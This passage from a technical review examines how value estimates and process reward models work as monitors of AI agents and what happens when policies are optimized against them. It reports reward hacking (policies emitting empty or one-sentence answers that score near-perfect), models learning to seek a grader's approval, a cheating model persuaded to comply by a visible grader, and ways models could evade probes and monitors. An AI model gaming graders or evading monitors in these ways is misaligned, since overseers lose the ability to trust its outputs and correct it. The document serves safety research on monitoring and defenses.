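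General-purpose language models did poorly as monitors in both studies. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was prompted but not specially trained, was far worse than PrefixGuard at ranking risky prefixes and raised false alarms on 43% of the successful runs in the AgentForesight test.

### Learning anomalies directly

A monitor can learn to recognize abnormal runs without estimating value. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one step in each of about 32,000 sound runs and had a language model continue from there. It then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the sound and altered runs to decide whether a run was abnormal and to find the first bad step. The fine-tuned model's F1 score for detection was 82%, compared with 70% for the same model without fine-tuning. It identified the faulty step and what was wrong with it in 54% of cases, while models without fine-tuning did so in less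 than 10%.

Value estimates would not reveal some of these anomalies. Liu and colleagues point out that anomalies need not cause a task to fail, and about a third of the altered runs still complete the task but include useless loops or detours, such as cleaning the same object again. A perfect estimate of success would stay high throughout such a run.

Artificial anomalies also make the test easier in some ways. The text after each altered step comes from a different writer than the original run, so the detector may partly be recognizing the writer. Detection still worked well on a kind of task left out of training, but accuracy at locating the altered step fell to 38%.

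In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a much smaller network almost entirely on normal runs. The network learns to match each plan to its task and to compress and reconstruct the plan's steps. A plan that doesn't fit its task, or that the network reconstructs badly, counts as abnormal. The network checks each run in 32 milliseconds, at least 17 times faster than the language models Advani compared it with.

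The detector's F1 score on artificial anomalies was between 0.88 and 0.94, and the published precision and recall imply false alarms on about 5% of normal runs. It also caught 86% of 3,802 abnormal runs from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failures from Who&When. Neither of those sets included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detector performed worse on runs of more than ten steps, which is a drawback for monitoring long reasoning.

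A detector like this flags what is unusual, which is not always what is harmful. If an agent regularly takes the same forbidden shortcut and the detector is trained on that agent's past runs, the shortcut will look normal.

### When success and safety come apart

An agent that succeeds by cheating has high value if the reward covers only the task, so watching for falls in value doesn't catch the cheating. Suppose an agent looking for a bug comes across the hidden answers to its tests and copies them. Its chance of passing jumps, so the TD error is positive. An overseer could also review sudden rises, but genuine breakthroughs cause those too.

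Huang and colleagues checked 359 runs by customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five rules, such as cancelling only pending orders and refunding only to permitted accounts. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule (7.9%), as did 19 of the 94 failed runs (20.2%). Failed runs broke rules more often, so an estimate of success gives some information about rule-breaking. But even a perfect predictor of success would have rated 21 of the 40 runs that broke a rule as successes.

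The harm was probably limited, because the shop's software rejected at least one forbidden action in all but five of the 21 cases. The researchers derived the rules by inspecting failed runs, so they may have missed kinds of rule-breaking that occur mainly in successful ones.

*AgentForesight* calls a run "safe" if it succeeds without a decisive error, and a footnote distinguishes this from safety in the alignment sense. The monitor's ability to separate safe from unsafe runs therefore doesn't show that it detects harm.

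### Training value on a safety cost

The natural reply is to estimate the chance of harm instead of the chance of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a *cost critic*, trained alongside the usual reward critic to predict

$$V_C = \mathbb{E}\left[c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $c_k$ is the safety cost $k$ steps from now and $\gamma$ is a discount on later costs. If the cost is 1 for a violation, the run ends there, and $\gamma$ is 1, then $V_C$ is the probability that the policy will commit a violation. An alarm could respond to sudden rises in this number even while the chance of success stays high. The toxicity experiment by Davidov and colleagues used the same idea for single sentences.

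In an early test on agents, *SafetyDrift* (2026) predicts violations with an absorbing Markov chain, a model in which a run moves between states at fixed probabilities until it enters one it can't leave. Suppose an agent that has opened a private file has, at each step, a 10% chance of leaking it, a 30% chance of finishing safely and a 60% chance of staying in the same state. The chance of an eventual leak is $0.1/(0.1+0.3) = 25\%$, well above the 10% risk at any single step. This eventual chance is a value function for a safety cost. The monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with 3.7 steps of warning. Those figures don't show how many harmless runs it would interrupt.

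Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a safety value for language model agents in simulated driving and online shopping. They measure the distance to failure, $\ell(s)$, at every step. For a shopping agent that must keep its user's bank balance above a month's living costs, this is the amount by which the balance exceeds that limit. The safety value is the best worst-case distance that any policy could still achieve:

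$$V_{\text{safe}} = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

If the safest remaining plan would leave the balance \$40 from the limit at its lowest point, the value is 40. A negative value means no plan can avoid failure. The zero-drift check doesn't apply because the value describes the safest possible policy rather than the one in use. When an action would make failure unavoidable, the system replaces it with a safer one. In the simulations, the system detected unsafe actions more accurately than guardrails trained on text labels, without hurting task performance.

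The distance to failure also helps with the main obstacle, a shortage of labels. If a violation occurs in one run out of 10,000, collecting 100 examples takes about a million runs, and serious harms may be rarer still. Harms are also harder to label than mathematics answers, which a program can grade, because somebody has to notice the harm first. And the overseer can't run fresh continuations from a dangerous prefix without a realistic simulation.

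A distance provides a label for every step, including steps in runs that end safely. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) similarly has a language model write a cost function for simulated control tasks that also counts near-violations as unsafe. *ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a safety critic for robots on distances scored by a model that reads images and text.

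Labels like these are plentiful, but they change what the score predicts. A monitor trained on near-violations will overestimate the chance of actual harm, and one trained on another model's judgments will repeat that model's mistakes. Each method also requires someone to specify the harm in advance. It is easy to measure how close a bank balance is to its limit, but there is no comparable measure of how close a model is to deceiving a user or quietly weakening a security check.

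## What happens when a policy is optimized against the score

Most of the error rates in the earlier sections come from monitors that had no influence on the policy, so they may not hold once the score affects what the policy writes. Pressure towards high scores favours good outputs, but also outputs that the estimator overrates. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. How bad the problem gets depends on whether people only read the score, use it to select among outputs, or train the policy on it.

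### Reading, selecting and training

If an overseer only reads the score, the score doesn't affect the policy's outputs. The estimator still makes mistakes, but at about the same rate as in a test of the same policy on similar problems.

Selecting responses by their score puts some optimization pressure on the score. In *best-of-N* selection, the policy writes $N$ responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. Suppose every candidate has a true value of 0.5 and the estimator adds random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest score will average about 0.64 among 8 candidates and 0.75 among 100, although the chosen response is no better than the others. An overseer who uses the same score to choose a response and to decide whether to trust it will therefore be overconfident.

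Best-of-N selection can only return responses that the policy generates. If the policy generates a response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, best-of-N returns it with probability at most $N\pi(y)$, because $y$ has to be among the $N$ samples. Even if the estimator badly overrates a response that turns up once in a million samples, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 attempts on average.

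Training has no such limit. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$. If $r(y)$ is the score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the policy that does best on this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the one-in-a-million response has a score of 1 and all others have a score of 0.1. With $\beta = 0.05$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{18}$, or about 66 million, and the best policy produces it 98.5% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy produces it only 0.8% of the time. A penalty can therefore keep an estimator's error from dominating the policy's output, but whether it does depends heavily on the penalty's strength. Real training may stop well before it reaches this optimum.

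### Best-of-N with real scorers

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested several scorers on up to 128 responses per problem. On MATH500, the share of problems with at least one correct response rose from 73.8% with 8 samples to 90.2% with 128. In the runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a standard PRM chose a correct response 54.2% of the time with 8 samples and 54.6% with 128, while an outcome model's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 49.2%.

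Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 128 gave the system almost no benefit. When the samples included a right answer, the PRM chose one 73% of the time with 8 samples but only 61% with 128. Part of this drop would occur even if the PRM's errors stayed the same, because some problems have only one or two right answers among 128 samples.

The paper's own scorer, CRM, did somewhat better. At each step it predicts the chance that the reasoning has just gone irrecoverably wrong, given that it had not done so before. It then multiplies the chances of having avoided this at every step to get $S(t)$, its estimate of the probability that the reasoning is still sound. CRM's choices improved from 53.0% to 56.6%. It gained more in a search that scored partial solutions, rising from 54.1% to 63.0% on one model as the number of candidates grew from 4 to 100.

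*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) also found that selection can remain useful with many samples. A PRM trained without correctness labels raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 14.6% with one response to 31.7% with 256. The gain over a majority vote was smaller with larger models.

A reasonable scorer usually remains useful under selection, although the benefits of selection can stall or reverse. The damage was greater for ReasonEval, which Park and colleagues found lowered accuracy when it chose among 64 attempts, and for the value-guided searches that fell behind repeated sampling.

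### Training on the score alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. The only reward was a PRM's score, with no answer checker. They ran the experiment with two PRMs.

Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, so it is a value model despite its name. During training, the average score it gave the policy's solutions rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. The policy wrote elaborate solutions, but its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

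Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores each step of a solution to detect errors, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to respond to every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because it contained no mistakes.

Signs of this weakness appeared before training. In Park and colleagues' tests, the same PRM gave most AIME problems near-perfect scores before the policy had written anything. Tiwari and colleagues also found that deleting the question lowered the PRM's scores by only 0.07 on average.

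To test how much of Skywork's higher score came from style, they rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. On problems from the 2025 AIME, the mean score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained policy, and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

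The remaining 57% of the gain did not depend on the exact wording, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, since accuracy hardly improved. The 43% attributed to style may also be slightly too high, because rephrasing lowers the scores of ordinary solutions too. With Skywork's 7-billion-parameter scorer, the average drop was 0.02. If the same correction applies to the smaller scorer used in training, the style share is about 38%.

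These conditions made reward hacking especially likely. The policy could solve almost none of the problems, so training rarely had a right answer to reinforce. A stronger policy or easier problems would have given it more sound reasoning to build on. The experiment shows that a policy can earn a near-perfect score with near-zero accuracy, but it included only two scorers and one small policy, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary training.

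### Agents and ensembles

In a more favourable setting, optimizing against the score helped at first but later did harm. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter agent on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. After each action, a scorer trained on 10,000 attempts predicted whether the agent would eventually succeed. The agent's success rate peaked at 82%, then fell to 70% after about 400 training steps, while the average score on validation tasks kept rising.

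Choudhury then trained several scorers on different parts of the data to see whether an ensemble would expose the problem. All of their scores rose during training, so an average would have hidden the decline. This is the danger of shared errors described earlier. The spread of the scores might still have been informative, but Choudhury considers it an open question how to detect over-optimization reliably without measuring success.

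Retraining the scorer helped more. In the main experiments, Choudhury alternated between training the agent and retraining the scorer on the new agent's attempts, while a penalty kept each agent close to the previous one. Success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. Within each round, success levelled off as the agent moved beyond the scorer's training data, and the next scorer allowed further improvement.

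The agent also gained less from best-of-16 selection after the third round (2.9 points) than after the first (10.4 points). Choudhury attributes this partly to over-optimization and partly to there being fewer failures left to fix. But the original agent had gained only 3.0 points despite having many more failures, so the pattern is weak evidence of over-optimization.

### An unsupervised scorer

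Gadetsky and colleagues compared their unsupervised PRM with one trained on human labels. Both started from the same language model and used the same solutions. To train theirs without labels, they used the language model to score how plausible each step was as the location of the first error, evaluating a batch of solutions together.

They then trained three policies with each PRM as the only reward. Each combination had three runs of up to 532 iterations. The reward was roughly the lowest step score.

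| Policy | PRM trained on human labels | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked around iteration 30 | Hacked around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked before iteration 50 | No hacking seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred iterations | No hacking seen |

With the human-labelled PRM, the policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, and these unfinished responses scored 0.94 to 0.99. Using the lowest step score as the reward encourages stopping early, because an additional step can lower the minimum but never raise it.

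The two Qwen2.5-Math policies show that training on a learned score can also work well. After training with the unsupervised PRM, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored about 4 points higher on average than the same policy trained with an answer checker. No hacking appeared in 532 iterations, but it might have appeared with more training.

A common precaution is to mix in some verified rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues added them for 10% of the data, but this did not reliably delay hacking. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the human-labelled PRM, hacking occurred earlier when verified rewards were included. A larger share of verified rewards might work better.

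The labels seem to matter more than the training method. The empty responses disappeared when another PRM was trained on the unsupervised PRM's labels with ordinary supervised training. Qwen2.5-7B instead put its whole solution into one long step, which still exploits how the reward counts steps.

### Why a critic used as a baseline is safer

Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates resist reward hacking when they serve as a baseline instead of a reward. In the simplest form of PPO, the update for an action $a$ after a prefix $s$ depends on the advantage $R - b(s)$, the final reward minus the critic's estimate. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

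$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing the policy can't change their sum. In the half-of-24 example, the average push towards the division sign is

$$0.82 \times 0.18 \times \big[(0.95-b)-(0.27-b)\big] \approx 0.10,$$

whatever the value of $b$. A bad baseline makes individual updates noisier, and so may slow learning, but it doesn't reward the policy for reaching text that the critic overrates.

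This argument holds for the simple form, but PPO often uses a blended advantage that sums TD errors with weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2$ and so on. The later estimates cancel out when $\lambda$ is 1, which gives $R - b(s)$ again, but some of them remain and act as rewards when $\lambda$ is below 1. At the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95, they make up almost all of the target for tokens far from the end, so the policy can gain by moving to a prefix that the critic overrates.

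PPO still has some protection in this case because developers refit the critic after every batch. If the policy reaches an overrated prefix and keeps failing, those failures become training data that should lower the critic's estimate, whereas a frozen PRM is never corrected this way.

Potential-based reward shaping offers a similar guarantee. It rewards each change in a score but keeps the original reward, so the best policy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues use this result to justify rewarding the policy for changes in $\log S(t)$. Over a whole response, those rewards add up to

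$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log S(t)-\log S(t-1)\big] = \log S(T),$$

because $S(0)=1$. If training also includes a verified final reward, the guarantee applies under the theorem's usual conditions. Without one, the total reward is just the scorer's final estimate, and the theorem gives no protection against errors in that estimate. Zhang and colleagues did train without verified rewards, and CRM performed about as well as an answer checker while other scorers were hacked. That is encouraging evidence about CRM, but it comes from the experiment rather than the theorem.

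Because of this distinction, the scores of a critic from ordinary PPO may still be useful to an overseer. But if developers start penalizing responses that the critic scores low, the score becomes a reward and the baseline argument no longer applies.

### Learning to seek a grader's approval

Reward hacking can be a narrow habit, such as always writing a short response. More broadly, training might teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their definition of a grader includes a monitor used after deployment, so a value estimate could count as a grader even if it was never used in training.

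In their example, a model from late in a training run was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Prompts like this aren't a reliable test, because a model may doubt what a prompt claims. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on artificial articles and textbooks. They made two copies of each model. One learned that graders reward a coding feature $f$ while developers want its opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the copies use the feature:

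$$\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}).$$

If the first copy used the feature 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Because another authority always wants the opposite, a general tendency to use the feature would not produce a gap.

They applied this to several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. The same pattern appeared in two tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether it kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded at the late checkpoint than at the early one.

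The measure was also tested on models with known tendencies. Training a 120-billion-parameter model to hack rewards raised its grader gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a second model that had learned hacking less strongly. These checks support the measure, although most involved coding style.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on flawed tasks. The model cheated on graded tasks but still refused ordinary harmful requests. Researchers could get it to comply with some of those requests by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible.

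None of these experiments used a value estimate as the grader, but they suggest that an overseer should test whether a policy behaves differently when its input indicates that a value monitor is scoring it. A policy could learn this general habit from training against other graders, so keeping the value monitor out of training may not prevent it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a framework for studying how such habits spread by separating the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that training could also favour related motives, some of which a test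 for reward-seeking alone may miss.

A trait can also spread without causing any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If $z$ is 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for others, and $w$ is the factor by which an update multiplies each response's probability, the trait's frequency changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w,z).$$

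Suppose 20% of responses sound very confident and, because these are right more often, an update multiplies their probability by 1.5 on average. The share of confident responses then rises to 30%, even though the reward depends only on correctness. In the paper's toy experiment, traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and rarer if they correlated negatively, but a trait that never appeared could not spread.

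Training a policy could make a monitor less accurate even if the monitor's score is not used in training. For example, if a value estimate overrates confident text and confidence correlates with reward, training on verified answers could make the monitor's errors more common. No experiment described here tests this directly, but the possibility is a reason to recheck a monitor after every substantial training run.

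### Defenses and their evidence

The simplest defense is to keep the monitor's score out of the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing flagged attempts can reinforce bad behavior that the monitor misses. A monitor that works at the start of training may therefore fail to detect reward hacking by the end.

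Developers can still read the monitor. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags across training steps and using them to investigate problems and decide whether to continue or change a run. This creates some selection pressure, because developers may keep the runs with fewer flags. But by the same argument as for best-of-N, choosing the best of ten runs makes ending up with a policy that evades the monitor at most ten times as likely. Training the policy on every flag creates much more pressure.

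A second defense is to recheck the scores against fresh continuations. One continuation per prefix is enough to test whether high scores have become inflated, provided the sample has enough prefixes. If 100 prefixes are scored near 0.9 and the scores are right, about 90 of the continuations should succeed, with a standard error of 3. Fewer than 80 successes would be strong evidence of inflation. The sample should include many high-scoring prefixes, because optimization concentrates errors there.

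This check would have exposed the Skywork run quickly. If the scores had been accurate, about 16 of 20 finished responses with an average score of 0.8 would have been right, but the policy's accuracy implies at most one. The main limitation is that a person or program has to grade the outcomes without relying on the same score. Choudhury's results suggest that retraining a scorer on fresh attempts can also repair it, at least for a few rounds.

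Rephrasing a solution and rescoring it is an easier test to run because it requires no right answers. For ordinary solutions, rephrasing changed the score of Skywork's larger model by −0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After training, the average drop was much larger, at 0.169. Tiwari and colleagues used rephrasing to explain the higher score, not to detect inflated scores, so the test's false-alarm and miss rates are unknown. It would probably have missed the Qwen failure, because an empty promise to solve a problem still contains no mistakes after rephrasing.

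Simple statistics can catch that kind of failure. In the runs by Gadetsky and colleagues, hacking coincided with a sudden rise in the score, a sharp drop in response length and a jump in the policy's distance from its starting point. The elaborate wrong solutions that Skywork rewarded might not have caused such an obvious change in length.

An overseer could also use scorers with different targets. Skywork and Qwen failed in different ways, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining complementary PRMs. A good value model should give a low score to a response that stops without an answer, while a PRM that checks for wrong steps may catch an elaborate mistake. Choudhury's ensemble is a reason to test this approach before relying on it, although its members differed only in their training data.

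These checks and the grader gap all lose some of their value if developers add them to the reward. In the discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses it in training.

### Training on internal signals

Probes make this problem harder to avoid because, if a probe seems to detect deception or unjustified confidence in a model's activations, developers may want to train the model to lower that signal. The usual objection is that such training can change the activations without changing the behaviour, so that the model still reasons badly but in a form the probe no longer detects. Even training that doesn't target an internal signal can shift it, as preference training shifted the value axis towards words such as "grapefruit".

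One possible exception, proposed in 2026, is a system that keeps beliefs and desires separate. One component would predict the world and learn only from prediction errors. Another would rate how desirable each plan is and learn from reward. A monitor could read the first component, and its output could set the reward for the second. The monitor's output would then not directly train the representations it reads.

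The argument uses human compassion as a model. People can feel distress because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even when they see and hear nothing of it. This suggests that the brain's reward signals respond to something inside its learned picture of the world. But wanting the friend to be well does not directly change the belief that the friend is suffering.

The most immediate objection is that current language models don't separate prediction from choice. The same weights support both, and reinforcement learning can change all of them. Some critics also doubt that the brain has a readable signal for anything as complicated as another person's mental state.

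Separation would also leave an indirect route to evasion. If a system already has two deceptive plans and the monitor detects only one, reward would reinforce the undetected plan whenever the system happened to try it, even if no training signal altered the system's beliefs. People do something similar when they avoid situations that would make them feel guilty instead of changing what they do. The argument's proponent accepts that this route exists and treats the approach as a research direction that may not work.

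Another proposal is to refit the probe at every training step so that it keeps up with the representations as they change. This might prevent simple evasion, but a linear probe would still fail if the model came to represent the distinction nonlinearly.

GRAFT, which Hu and colleagues tested, is a more practical way to control where the training signal goes. When a monitor flags an attempt as reward hacking, GRAFT confines the resulting updates to a separate set of parameters, which developers remove after training. In the experiments, removing these parameters could prevent reward hacking, including hacks the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. But the experiments used only small models and simple monitors. Using a value estimate to flag attempts would also be risky, because many low-scoring attempts are ordinary mistakes, and developers could end up deleting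 what the model usefully learned from them.
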